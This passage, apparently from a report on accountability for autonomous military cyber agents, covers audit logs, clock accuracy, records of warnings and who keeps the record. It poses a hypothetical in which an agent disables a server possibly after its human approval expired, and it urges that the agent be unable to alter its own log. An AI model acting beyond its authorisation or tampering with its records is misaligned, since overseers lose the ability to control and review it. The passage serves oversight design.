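| Actions and the data behind them | What the agent did, when and on what evidence | Whether the agent caused the damage |
| Alerts | Which warnings reached whom | Whether the commander should have known |
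| Human decisions | What the officer saw and approved | Whether the approval was informed |

Differences of a few minutes can matter. Suppose the officer approves the strike at 14:00, the approval expires at 14:30, and the agent's log records that it disabled the server at 14:33. The strike appears unauthorised. But if the agent's clock could be wrong by up to five minutes in either direction, the strike took place sometime between 14:28 and 14:38, and the reviewer cannot tell whether the approval was still valid. The reviewer could have settled the question if both records had used a shared, regularly checked clock.

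A missing record of a warning could prevent a finding against the commander. Suppose an exercise a week earlier had shown that the agent mistook shared servers for purely military ones. If the log records that a warning about this reached the commander's office but not whether anyone opened it, a prosecutor cannot use the log to prove that the commander knew. The prosecutor could still argue that the commander should have known. If nobody kept the warning, that argument may fail too, and a commander who had acted properly on the warning would have trouble proving that. B's claim against the state would require proof that the defender's agent unlawfully disabled the server, but not the log or the warning.

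A complete record can also be too large to read in full. Reviewers could start with every action outside the network, every breach of a limit and every period with missing entries, then sample the rest.

The unit that runs the agent should not hold the only copy of the record, and the agent should not be able to alter it. A gap in the record may benefit people who made a mistake, so the force also needs a rule for gaps. A criminal court could not convict an officer merely because a log was missing, but the force could directly order its personnel to keep the log and discipline anyone who failed to do so.
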